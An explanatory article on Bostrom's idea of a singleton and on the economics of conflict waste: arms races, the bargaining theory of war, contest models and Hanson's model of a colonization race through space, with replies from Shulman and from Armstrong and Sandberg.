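# Singletons and central coordination as remedies for the waste of conflict

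## What is a singleton, and what is conflict waste?

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough that nobody inside or outside it can challenge its position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with a single member. Writers on the long-term future use the idea to ask what humanity would gain or lose under one highest authority. Much of the argument for a singleton is that it could avoid the waste of conflict, in which independent powers arm against each other, fight, and race for territory, consuming resources that could be put to better use. The objection is that nobody could stop a single authority if it did something wrong.

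### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power. A hegemon, meaning a power strong enough to impose its terms on the rest, also falls short if a rival could one day catch up with it.

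Whether a government is a singleton also depends on what is within its reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach. But many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would be a singleton. So would a superintelligent machine, if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a human mind that someone copies into a computer and enhances until it dominates the world.

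His other two examples have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. Bostrom would count those values and everyone who holds them as one "agency" in his broad sense. In the second, a moral code includes a rule that followers favour each other. Once enough people live by the code and can check on each other, an outsider does better by joining, so the code may spread to everyone. If it prescribes enough to produce coordinated action by world society, it is also a singleton.

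A world government is only one kind of singleton. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) says that the single power "may be, but need not be, a world government". Bostrom's examples can all solve coordination problems on a global scale. A singleton could contain millions of people with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. A limited singleton works in roughly this way, monopolizing force and keeping the peace but leaving other matters to independent societies.

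If every arrangement that solves global coordination problems counts as a singleton, then the claim that only a singleton can solve them is nearly true by definition. A very effective system of treaties would become a singleton just by working. To keep the claim open to question, the distinction between a singleton and a decentralized order has to depend on the first of Bostrom's two powers. An order is decentralized (many authors say "multipolar") if several actors remain independent and no authority above them could stop them from breaking their agreements, however well those agreements work.

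### Bostrom's case for and against

Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He lists four problems that a good singleton would solve but a world of many independent agencies might not.

The first is arms races. These could end in enormous destruction or extinction, and Bostrom notes that they "are costly even when they do not emanate in war". The second is a race to colonize space that would burn up resources everyone could have shared, an outcome the economist Robin Hanson predicted from a model of such a race. The third is extreme inequality, where one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everybody else or to take most of what there is. Bostrom admits that the winner might then form a singleton of its own, but argues that one founded beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

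The fourth problem is evolution in a bad direction, and his 2004 paper gives two scenarios. In one, minds running on computers hand over more of their functions to specialized modules because the modules are cheaper, until no conscious being remains in a rich and busy economy. In the other, the workers are still conscious but do only drudgery, since play, art and friendship no longer help anyone to compete. Either result could happen without anyone wanting it, because those who keep their hobbies lose ground to those who don't. A singleton could change which traits help in competition.

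Only arms races and the space race clearly involve conflict. Inequality concerns who gets what, and the evolutionary scenarios could happen even if the competitors were peaceful. A full account of the waste that ending conflict would prevent would therefore leave out part of Bostrom's case.

The main disadvantage is that the singleton might be a bad one. States go bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Bostrom says the damage is limited when a single state fails today because competitors overtake it or other states intervene, some of its people leave, technology filters in from abroad, and the sight of more flourishing societies encourages reformers. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton, though a good one might keep a variety of societies within itself to lower the risk.

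Bostrom mentions two lesser drawbacks. Extra layers of bureaucracy could cancel some of the gains, and trying to found a singleton by force against opponents with significant power could be very dangerous, as could trying to prevent one. The main risk is so serious because a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might, Bostrom writes, be stable forever. If so, its founding could bring about value lock-in, an event after which the values that guide powerful actors stay confined to a much smaller set than before for a very long time.

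Bostrom guesses that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He bases this forecast partly on the long trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. The forecast does not imply that a singleton would be good or bad.

### Four kinds of conflict waste

Conflict waste consists of the resources that rivals destroy in fighting or spend on arming, deterring, racing and threatening, and that a costless, enforceable agreement would save. The concept rests on a distinction Vilfredo Pareto drew in 1906 between producing goods and appropriating goods that others have produced. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025) defines conflict as a situation in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, unlike the efforts of workers in a factory, which add together. If two equally matched states dispute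 a province and both double their armies, each has the same chance of winning it as before, so neither gains anything from the added forces.

Destruction in war is the most visible kind of conflict waste. Skaperdas and Vaidya review a study by Benmelech and Monteiro that covers 115 conflicts and 145 countries over 75 years. Economies hit by war lost on average a cumulative 13% of GDP over the ten years after it began, compared with similar countries that escaped it, and the loss was 20% for civil wars. The civil-war figure slightly weakens the case for a single authority, because civil wars break out inside states that already have a government at the top. A true singleton could by definition prevent them, but a world government that fell short of that definition might not.

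The next kind, standing arms and deterrence, costs money even if nobody fires a shot. World military spending in 2023 was more than $2 trillion, or about 2.3% of world GDP. Skaperdas and Vaidya think such official figures may be too low, since they omit some spending on intelligence, long-term care of veterans and nominally civilian research that is really military. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out in *Economics of Conflict* that arms serve as a bargaining tool and a deterrent even without open conflict. But one side's bargaining gains are mostly the other side's losses, and a reliable agreement on the same division would have spared both the expense of arming.

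Races for unclaimed resources also waste effort, because when a resource goes to whoever arrives first, each competitor spends more on speed than the resource would justify. Something similar happens when ownership is unsettled. The five states around the Caspian Sea have no agreed formula for dividing its oil, and Skaperdas and Vaidya think the region's oil wealth contributes to both disputes and arming.

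A civilization with no rivals would still have some reason to hurry into space, because the expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the volume we could ever affect out of reach. A million years of waiting would lose one part in five thousand. On this estimate, a civilization alone in its region should accept a year's delay if it improves its spacecraft, its safety or the quality of what it builds by one part in five billion. If a civilization hurries much more than this because someone else might get there first, what it loses through the extra hurry is conflict waste.

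The fourth kind of waste comes from threats that someone carries out. The research organisation Forethought describes how they could arise in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*. A group could bind itself to produce things that another group regards as bad unless the second group hands over resources. If the second group gives in, the resources themselves are transferred rather than wasted. If it refuses, the first group may carry out the threat. The loss can then exceed the resources used up, because a star whose energy goes into producing what the victims most abhor is worse for them than a burnt-out star, which is worth nothing to anyone. Forethought thinks that threats, if nobody prevents them, could destroy much of the future's value or even make the future worse than none at all. This is the hardest of the four kinds to quantify because nobody knows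 how often advanced societies would make and carry out such threats.

### What does not count

Much rivalry produces something useful. Firms that cut prices to win customers leave those customers better off. Skaperdas and Vaidya give the examples of employees competing for a promotion, whose extra work may benefit the organisation, and athletes, whose competition entertains the crowd. They reserve the term "pure conflict" for contests with no benefit to third parties. Conflict waste is also narrower than rivalry, because agreements to stop competing on price, for promotions or in sport would destroy value.

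Military research is a mixed case, since the internet and many advanced materials came partly out of it. Skaperdas and Vaidya reply that a society that wants such by-products could pay for civilian research directly. This seems right, although it assumes that governments would fund that research without the threat of a rival. A fair estimate of conflict waste would subtract the value of only those by-products that would not have existed without military research.

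Transfers do not count as conflict waste either. If one state cedes a territory intact to another, the loser may have suffered an injustice, but no resource has been destroyed. Lobbying and lawsuits are often wasteful, but they go on under every government we know of and would presumably continue under a singleton.

The word "costless" in the definition describes a theoretical benchmark. Skaperdas and Vaidya borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's word "Nirvana" for models in which property rights enforce themselves perfectly and for free. Actual enforcement requires police, inspectors and courts, and a singleton would have to pay for them too. Total conflict waste is therefore an upper limit on what a singleton could save by ending conflict.

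### Why a small percentage could matter

The stakes look largest for a civilization that spreads beyond Earth. Its cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy it could ever reach and use. Ord estimates that we could affect about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, if the expansion of space keeps accelerating as in the standard cosmological model. That is less than 5% of the galaxies we can see today. The estimate assumes travel at nearly the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, we could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Other civilizations may also have claimed some of the matter before we reach it.

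One percent of Ord's lower figure is 10¹⁹ stars. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposes that about 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star. A one percent loss would then leave room for 10²⁹ fewer people at any one time, about ten billion billion times the Earth's present population. Military spending at a percentage that looks tolerable in a national budget would use up hundreds of millions of galaxies.

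Numbers like these are easy to misuse, because the same multiplication also applies to the risks. Suppose that independent powers would waste 2% of the endowment, while a singleton would waste nothing but have a 3% chance of ruining everything. The independent powers would keep 98%, and the singleton would keep 97% on average. The number of stars doesn't affect this comparison, which depends only on the percentage saved and the probability of disaster. Bostrom reasons similarly that cutting the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

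How much these percentages matter also depends on what people value. People who could get nearly everything they want from one galaxy have little reason to mind losing 1% of twenty billion. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains, self-interested wants usually level off quickly as wealth grows, while altruistic wants level off more slowly and may not level off at all. Conflict waste on a cosmic scale therefore mainly worries people who think twice the resources can do about twice the good.

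### The comparison to be made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people, could make these questions practical sooner than the distances suggest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might gain such a large lead, if progress then became fast enough, that it would in effect become a world government. AGI could also provide the surveillance and enforcement that a permanent order would need.

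A singleton should be compared with the best decentralized order that people could actually reach, including the treaties and defences that order could sustain. The costs of conflict differ enormously between times and places, and Skaperdas and Vaidya trace the differences to legal protection, the capacity of states and norms of behaviour, all of which people can change. The singleton, too, should be one that people could actually found, with its running costs and its chance of going wrong included. Assuming unending war without a singleton, or tyranny under one, makes the argument easy to win but doesn't help anyone choose.

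How much a singleton saves can depend heavily on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that an unregulated world would waste 10% of its resources on conflict, that good treaties would reduce this to 3%, and that a singleton would spend 1% on keeping order. The singleton would save 9% of the world's resources compared with the unregulated world, but only 2% compared with the world with treaties. In the second comparison, only that 2% can be weighed against the danger of tyranny.

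## Why do rivals waste resources when a bargain would serve them all?

Two rivals who arm heavily and end up with equal shares could have agreed on equal shares at the start and kept the money. Economists explain this waste by modeling how much rivals choose to spend on arms, while political scientists use bargaining theory to explain why some rivals go on to fight. In both accounts, every party can act sensibly and still end up worse off than it needed to be.

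### Guns and butter

The basic model has n rivals and no authority above them. Each has the same resources, R, and chooses how much to spend on arms. A rival that spends g on arms uses the rest, R − g, to produce goods, which economists by custom call butter. The rivals then divide all the butter, including what each made for itself, according to their arms. The formula for the division is a contest function, and in its most common version

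share of rival i = gᵢᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ + … + gₙᵐ).

The share can represent either a rival's chance of winning everything in a war or its portion of a settlement that reflects the war's likely outcome. The two interpretations give the same expected result if the rivals are indifferent to risk and war destroys nothing.

The number m measures how strongly a lead in arms increases a rival's share of the butter. Suppose one of two rivals spends twice as much on arms as the other. If m is 1, it gets two thirds of the butter. If m is 0.5, it gets about 59%, and if m is close to zero, it gets hardly more than half, because chance decides nearly everything. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) suggests that m was higher in the Thirty Years' War, with its large armies and artillery, than in the days of feudal levies. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate contest functions from data when they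 surveyed the field in *Economics of Conflict*, so the values of m here are only illustrations.

To find how much each rival arms, consider one that moves a single unit of resources from butter to guns. Write s for its share and Y for everyone's total output. With this contest function, the extra unit of arms raises its share by m·s(1 − s)/g, so it gains that much of Y. Total output falls by one unit, but the rival would have received only its share s of that unit anyway. It stops adding arms when the gain equals the loss:

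m·s(1 − s)·Y / g = s, which simplifies to g = m(1 − s)·Y.

Identical rivals all choose the same g, so each gets a share of 1/n, and total output is n(R − g). Putting these into the equation gives g = m(n − 1)(R − g), and therefore

share of resources spent on arms = g / R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1)).

For two rivals this is m/(1 + m), the result in *Economics of Conflict*. The table shows the outcome if each rival starts with 100 units.

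| Rivals (n) | Effect of arms (m) | Share spent on arms | Butter each rival ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | one third | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | one half | 50 |
| 5 | 1 | four fifths | 20 |

Without arms, each rival would have had 100 in every case. Adding rivals makes things worse because each keeps a smaller share of what it produces. One of five equal rivals keeps only a fifth of any extra butter it makes, while an extra gun helps it take butter from the other four. The formula leaves out alliances, which could reduce the number of separate contestants.

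No rival gains by disarming alone. With two rivals and m equal to 1, each spends 50 on arms and receives 50 units of butter. If one of them cut its arms to 40, total butter output would rise to 110, but its share would fall from half to four ninths, leaving it with about 49 units.

An agreement to disarm together has a different problem. Suppose the rivals promise to spend only 10 each, which would give each 90 units of butter. If one keeps its promise, the other does best by secretly spending about 35. The cheat then gets about 121 and the honest rival about 35. Each side can foresee this, so neither has reason to trust the promise.

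### How much is really up for seizure?

The model makes the extreme assumption that rivals can capture all of each other's output. Actual military spending is about 2.3% of world output, far below half. To get 2.3% from the formula with two rivals, m would have to be about 0.024, so low that a state that doubled its arms would raise its share only from 50% to about 50.4%. A likelier explanation is that most of the world's output can't be seized.

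Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a contest over a fixed prize, in which the rivals keep everything else they own. Two equal rivals then each spend m/4 of the prize's value on arms. If two states with incomes of 100 dispute a province worth 10, and m is 1, each spends 2.5. Together they spend half the province's value, but only 2.5% of their combined income.

The guns-and-butter figures are therefore best read as showing what could happen if nothing were secure. How closely a real world matches them depends on how much of each side's wealth a rival could take, which strong defences can reduce.

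### Rich and poor rivals

Rivals are seldom identical, and their differences affect which bargains they would accept. Suppose one state has 120 units of resources and the other 80, with m still equal to 1. In the model, each spends 50 units on arms. The richer state produces 70 units of butter and the poorer one 30, yet each receives 50. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into arms.

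Differences in productivity have an even stronger effect. Suppose two states have 100 units of resources each, but one can make four times as much butter from a unit as the other. The productive state gives up four units of butter for each gun it makes, while its rival gives up one. The productive state therefore makes half as many guns and ends up with a third of the total butter. With secure property, it would have had 400 units of butter and its rival 100. In the contest, they get about 83 and 167.

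The less productive state gains from the contest even though the two states together lose half their potential output. It would therefore refuse an agreement that let each side keep what it produced. It might accept one that gave it at least 167 of the full 500, which could still leave the productive state up to four times as well off as in the contest. A bargain that benefits both states may therefore have to reward one of them for being dangerous.

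Skaperdas sees a historical parallel in the peoples of the Central Asian steppe, who repeatedly conquered richer and more settled states. He warns against taking the result too literally, because it doesn't hold for every way of modelling production and because productive states are sometimes the powerful ones. He also cites work by Gonzalez on a further loss that military budgets don't include. A state may reject a better technology, even a free one, if adopting it would weaken its position in the contest.

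### When a world without a ruler is stable

A contest of this kind can last a long time even though it is wasteful. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) uses the word anarchy for any situation in which rivals, with no authority over them, take and hold resources, and he regards it as a spontaneous order. His examples include international struggles for resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, and male elephant seals fighting over females.

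Hirshleifer finds that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low enough m in the contest function) and each participant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

If m is too high, a small lead in arms wins nearly everything, and the winner can use its gains to extend the lead. The table shows how the income condition can fail. Five equal rivals with m equal to 1 are left with 20 units each. If a society needs 22 to survive, they can't all last. If one collapsed, the remaining four would spend three quarters of their resources on arms and keep 25 each, which is enough to survive.

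Anarchy can break down into a hierarchy, where somebody rules, or into what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, where nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, as fish do in the open sea. A decentralized order that breaks down may therefore end up with a ruler nobody chose, after the rivals have already spent resources on the contest.

### Why there is nearly always a deal better than war

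War is harder to explain than arming, because both sides know beforehand that fighting will leave them less to divide. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard analysis.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. A is better off with any peaceful split that gives it more than 0.6, and B is better off with any that gives it more than 0.2. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

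Risk aversion widens the range further, because a settlement avoids the gamble of war. Skaperdas adds that victory often leaves people with the wrong mix of resources. A winner may hold more land than its people can work, while refugees crowd into what remains of the losing state.

Lake and Wan (2025) trace this way of thinking to the economist Ronald Coase, who set out the conditions under which private parties will bargain to an efficient result. The parties need a legal framework of liability, perfect information and bargaining that costs nothing. Rival states have no such framework above them and keep a lot of information secret.

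Older explanations of war focused on the lack of an authority over states. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon replies that this explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose to fight when a deal would waste less.

He makes a similar objection to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer can make its neighbours less safe. If A builds tanks to protect its border, B can't be sure they will stay there, so B builds tanks too, and A then has more to fear than before. The dilemma may well drive arms races, but to explain a war we also need to know what kept A and B from agreeing on a split inside the bargaining range.

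### Secrets and bluffs

One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. In the example, suppose A still believes it would win with probability 0.7, while B has a secret weapon and puts its own chance at 0.6. A will accept no less than 0.6 and B no less than 0.5. Together they want at least 1.1 of a territory worth 1, so no bargaining range remains.

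B could tell A about the weapon, but A has little reason to believe it, because B would have every reason to claim the weapon even without having one. Fearon therefore blames private information combined with the incentive to misrepresent it, since the rivals could easily fix ignorance alone by talking.

A state that can't tell whether its opponent is bluffing may reasonably risk war. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% probability that A is weak and would settle for 0.4, and a 40% probability that A is strong and would fight for anything less than 0.6. If B offers 0.6, it avoids war and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when A is weak and fights a war worth 0.2 to it when A is strong, for an average of 0.44. B therefore does better on average with the lower offer, even though it carries a 40% risk of war.

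Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that secrets can explain long wars. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell also points to the British, who were very unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and kept making concessions. They went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about him, when the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating his demands in the East.

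### Promises that nobody can enforce

The other obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a promise credible because it could later gain by breaking it. This problem can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other.

Powell's main case is a rapid shift in power. Suppose A and B divide a territory that yields 1 unit a year. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but A is growing fast, and from next year on A would win with probability 0.7. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield.

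If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, A could insist on at least 0.56 a year, because A could then expect that much from fighting, and B would get no more than 0.44. A could try to prevent the attack by giving B the whole of this year's yield. That would put B 0.44 ahead this year but at least 0.12 behind in every later year, so after four of those later years B would be worse off overall than if it had attacked.

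A and B would both prefer a certain treaty to war. It would give B 0.6 and A 0.4 every year, whereas A can expect only 0.24 a year if B attacks now. But next year A could get more by threatening war than by keeping the treaty. B can see this, and A cannot commit to keeping it, so B attacks.

In Powell's analysis, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period is worth more than a war would destroy. The shift in the example is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 a year, more than the 0.2 a war would destroy. If the same shift had been spread over four years, with A's chance of winning rising by 0.1 a year, each step would have been worth only 0.08, and A and B could have stayed at peace.

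The same mechanism explains several kinds of war that look different. When striking first gives a large advantage, either side can increase its power by attacking, so neither can credibly promise to wait. Some territory also provides military strength. A state that gives up high ground such as the Golan Heights is weaker in the next negotiation, and the other side cannot credibly promise not to demand more.

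Powell reduces even disputes over indivisible things to this problem. Two claimants can't split a throne, but they could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them. Both would do better on average because they would avoid the losses of war. Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But a lottery for a throne fails if the loser can still raise an army.

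Powell also describes how states may choose war because peace is too expensive. Suppose a state must spend 10% of its income every year, indefinitely, to deter a neighbour. A war would cost it two years' income, including the risk of defeat, and would remove the threat permanently. A state that gives full weight to the next thirty years would find the war cheaper. *Economics of Conflict* similarly finds that caring more about the future can make rivals more willing to fight, because it raises the value of getting rid of a rival permanently. People often expect patience to encourage cooperation instead.

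This account treats each state as a single rational actor. Fearon sets aside leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, although he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. A leader who personally loses nothing by fighting has much less reason to look for a deal.

### Peace does not end the waste

Even states that always settle have a reason to arm, because the likely result of a war determines what each can demand. In the earlier example, peaceful splits gave A between 0.6 and 0.8. If A buys enough arms to raise its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9. If B then buys enough arms to move the range back, both states have paid for arms and the range is the same as before.

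The guns-and-butter model leads to the same answer. The calculation didn't require anyone to fight, since the rivals could divide the butter peacefully in proportion to their chances of winning. Two equal rivals with m equal to 1 would still spend half their resources on arms even if they never fought.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, studies how far states could limit their spending on arms by themselves. In his model, two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter an attack, take territory, and get its way on other disputed issues. The states can cooperate by keeping their arms low, but only down to a limit Fearon calls the war constraint. Below that limit, one of them may do better by arming and attacking.

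A state that must keep paying for deterrence gets less out of peace, so it has less to lose by going to war. Its neighbour must then arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the neighbour too and tightens the constraint on both. Better knowledge of each other's intentions would not remove Fearon's feedback, because it does not depend on uncertainty about them. In the usual account of the security dilemma, by contrast, the trouble comes from states that want only to keep what they have but can't be sure that others feel the same.

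*Economics of Conflict* stresses that how much rivals arm under a settlement also depends heavily on the bargaining rules and norms they share. Suppose two equal rivals by custom split half of all output evenly and let arms decide only the other half. With m equal to 1, they would spend a third of their resources on arms instead of half, a saving of a sixth that requires no authority above them. The custom would be harder to maintain if one side became strong enough to gain by ignoring it.

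### What an enforcer adds

An authority that can punish cheating changes what rivals can credibly promise. When two rivals agreed to spend only 10 each on arms, a cheat could raise its income from 90 to about 121. A penalty of a little over 30 would remove the temptation if every cheat were caught and punished. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be a little over 60. In the case of shifting power, an enforcer could hold A to the treaty that gave A 0.4 a year, so B would have no reason to attack while B was still strong.

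An enforcer helps less when the problem is that rivals keep secrets from each other. A and B might still disagree about what each deserves, and each might still bluff. But the enforcer could make war a losing choice for both, so that their disagreement ended in a court or a stalemate. It could also inspect both sides' arms, which rivals are often reluctant to let each other do.

The enforcer must have no serious rivals, or the contest will start again among would-be enforcers. Konrad and Skaperdas find that lords who compete to provide protection can use up everything that collective protection would have saved.

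When two equal rivals compete and m equals 1, each ends up with 50 units of butter but could have 100 if neither armed. Each could therefore give a single enforcer nearly 50 units to keep both disarmed and still be better off. An enforcer strong enough to collect that much could probably collect more. The rivals would have to rely on its promise not to, and no higher authority could enforce that promise.

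## How much could conflict cost a civilization spreading through space?

SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025. That was 2.5% of world output, up from 2.4% in 2024. Russia spent 7.5% of its output, and Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, spent 40%. These figures are a poor guide to the far future, when the share could be lower or higher. Settlers who live light-years apart might need much smaller forces than neighbouring states do, since attacks over such distances would be slow and take a lot of resources. But the stars, unlike most land on Earth, have no owners yet, and a race to claim them could use more resources than armies do.

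### A race with no property rights

Hanson (1998) models such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A "seed" is a craft that can build a colony from local materials. It lands at an oasis, and the resulting colony launches its own seeds.

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. He thinks enforcement would be especially hard against craft moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone. Finally, he assumes that natural selection can act on colonists, because their goals vary enough and their colonies are independent enough to pursue those goals. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the front of the wave after enough generations will be those whose strategy moves them outward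 fastest, whatever the first settlers intended.

The model turns on how many seeds a colony can deliver alive to the next region:

G = R / (C·A).

R is the amount of resources the colony has at launch, after subtracting those used for launching equipment. C is the amount of resources each seed requires, which rises with the seed's speed and toughness. A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. The colony launches R/C seeds, of which R/(AC) survive.

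A line of colonies dies out if G stays below 1 and multiplies if G is above 1. In ordinary population growth, the line with the highest G would win, but at the frontier speed matters more. The table compares two invented strategies for crossing 20 light-years to the next oasis.

| | Patient colonists | Hasty colonists |
|---|---|---|
| Years of growth before launch | 100 | 50 |
| Resources at launch (R) | 1,000 | 400 |
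| Flight speed, as a share of light speed | 20% | 40% |
| Cost of each seed (C) | 1 | 4 |
| Seeds needed for one survivor (A) | 10 | 100 |
| Surviving seeds per colony (G) | 100 | 1 |
| Years per generation, including the flight | 200 | 100 |
| Average speed of advance, as a share of light speed | 10% | 20% |

After a thousand years, the hasty colonists are 200 light-years out and the patient ones only 100. The patient colonists could have many more descendants, but every oasis they reach near the frontier may already have an owner.

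Hanson therefore looks for the strategy that covers the most distance per year, counting both flight and growth time, while keeping G at 1 or more. Colonists at the front with a G of 2 could launch a little earlier or fly a little faster, which would leave them with fewer surviving seeds but put them ahead. Competition converts any surplus into speed until G falls to exactly 1. On average, only one of the seeds that a frontier colony launches then survives to found another colony, however many it launches.

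Frontier colonists would also spend far more resources on tougher seeds. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, and the danger is the same at every point along the way. Halving the danger per light-year has the same effect as halving the distance, so it raises the odds of survival to one in a million. A colony would gain by building the tougher seeds even if each took nearly a million times the resources of a plain one.

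### What burns and what is left over

Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Racing colonists want only what they can quickly turn into more seeds. Collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, may take too long to be worthwhile, and in the model some oases never attract a colony at all. The wave would leave few people and much unused matter and energy behind its front.

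Later writers sometimes describe more complete destruction. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) argues that arms races sharply reduce how efficiently a civilization uses its resources, and that expanding empires would leave a "largely exhausted volume of space" behind a front of industrial activity. Ćirković links this picture to Hanson's model, but in that model many resources remain. Hanson was mainly trying to explain why we see so many unused resources in the sky if alien colonists might once have passed through.

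We can't use the model to calculate what share of the cosmic endowment a race would destroy without knowing how much of the endowment can support rapid growth. If that were 5%, the race itself could burn at most 5%, and the fate of the other 95% would depend on whether anyone stayed behind or came back to use it.

Hanson took up that question ten years later in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He explains that colonists could divert a tiny fraction of their resources to settling down and still stay competitive for a long time. If a few stayed at every oasis, or even at a few rare ones, their descendants could soon fill the region. Competition at the front selects only weakly against staying. If nobody stayed, the loss from abandonment could be much larger than the loss from the race.

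A slower second wave might also use what the first one left. Hanson calculates that a wave from the same origin at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance. He says such slower waves are perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. He also leaves out property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies, which could prevent the race.

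In the later account, Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He thinks coordination could still control the outcome if it began early enough, because while the home system is growing fast, richer and more advanced latecomers can overrun anyone who breaks the rules by leaving. Once growth there slows and a varied group of colonists has a long head start, no threat or reward from home can reach the front in time to change what happens there.

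### Can colonists who want more than speed keep up?

Selection for speed would be most alarming if only people who cared solely about speed could win. In a 2012 reply to Hanson, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, questioned whether only such people could win. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The question is how much faster the Locusts could expand.

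Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would lose very little ground to the Locusts. They can race at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies they can reach, and build good lives afterwards. Their probes would need to carry instructions for that later stage, but any probe must already carry an enormous amount of information to navigate and build. Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might slow travel by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall about a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts covered 10 billion light-years, which is much less than the differences that chance would produce.

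Colonists can only ever reach a limited region, so the race ends before this tiny handicap in speed can add up to a decisive one, as it eventually would in an endless universe. Shulman adds that digital instructions can include error correction, which would make the Eudaimonians' descendants much less likely to mutate into Locusts along the way.

He also expects the incentive to burn resources to fade. Early in the race, a small gain in speed can bring in many later colonies. As the reachable universe fills up, there is less left to win, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last systems they settle. Hanson accepted that patient colonists could win this way but noted that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

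The reply is persuasive about who would win, but weaker on how many resources the race would consume. The Eudaimonians keep up by racing, so they too would burn whatever the race requires while it lasts. They may also have to share the universe with the Locusts. If each side gets half, the Eudaimonians might regard the outcome as only half as good as having everything, but that loss would come from dividing resources rather than wasting them in conflict. Shulman's plan also requires that the Eudaimonians can hold their systems once they stop racing.

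### How far can one voyage go?

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilization could do without nearly all of them. It could launch probes from its home region directly to every galaxy within reach, instead of spreading from star to star. Each probe would build copies of itself on arrival and send them to the stars of that galaxy. Two or three stages would be enough to cover every reachable star.

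They estimate that launching the probes would take very little energy. In one version, a 30-gram self-copying machine travels in a 15-tonne fusion-powered probe, most of which is fuel for slowing down. The civilization launches two such probes at 80% of light speed towards each of 762 million galaxies. Solar collectors surrounding the sun, built from Mercury's material, would gather enough energy for all the launches in about six hours. With a 500-tonne machine, this would take about 11,400 years, which is still a very small part of a star's life.

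If at most two or three steps separate the founders from their most distant colonies, selection has little opportunity to change what the colonists want. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the colonists would not tend to waste resources in the way Hanson describes, and that the founders would find the project easier to control.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about engineering. In his later account, Hanson explicitly assumes that nobody will be able to make a seed that travels a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg assume somebody will, and they identify the density of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of rockets as the weakest parts of their design. Ten times as much coarse dust as they suppose would make it difficult to get beyond our local group of galaxies. Colonists might then have to travel in short hops, and Hanson's selection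 effect could apply again.

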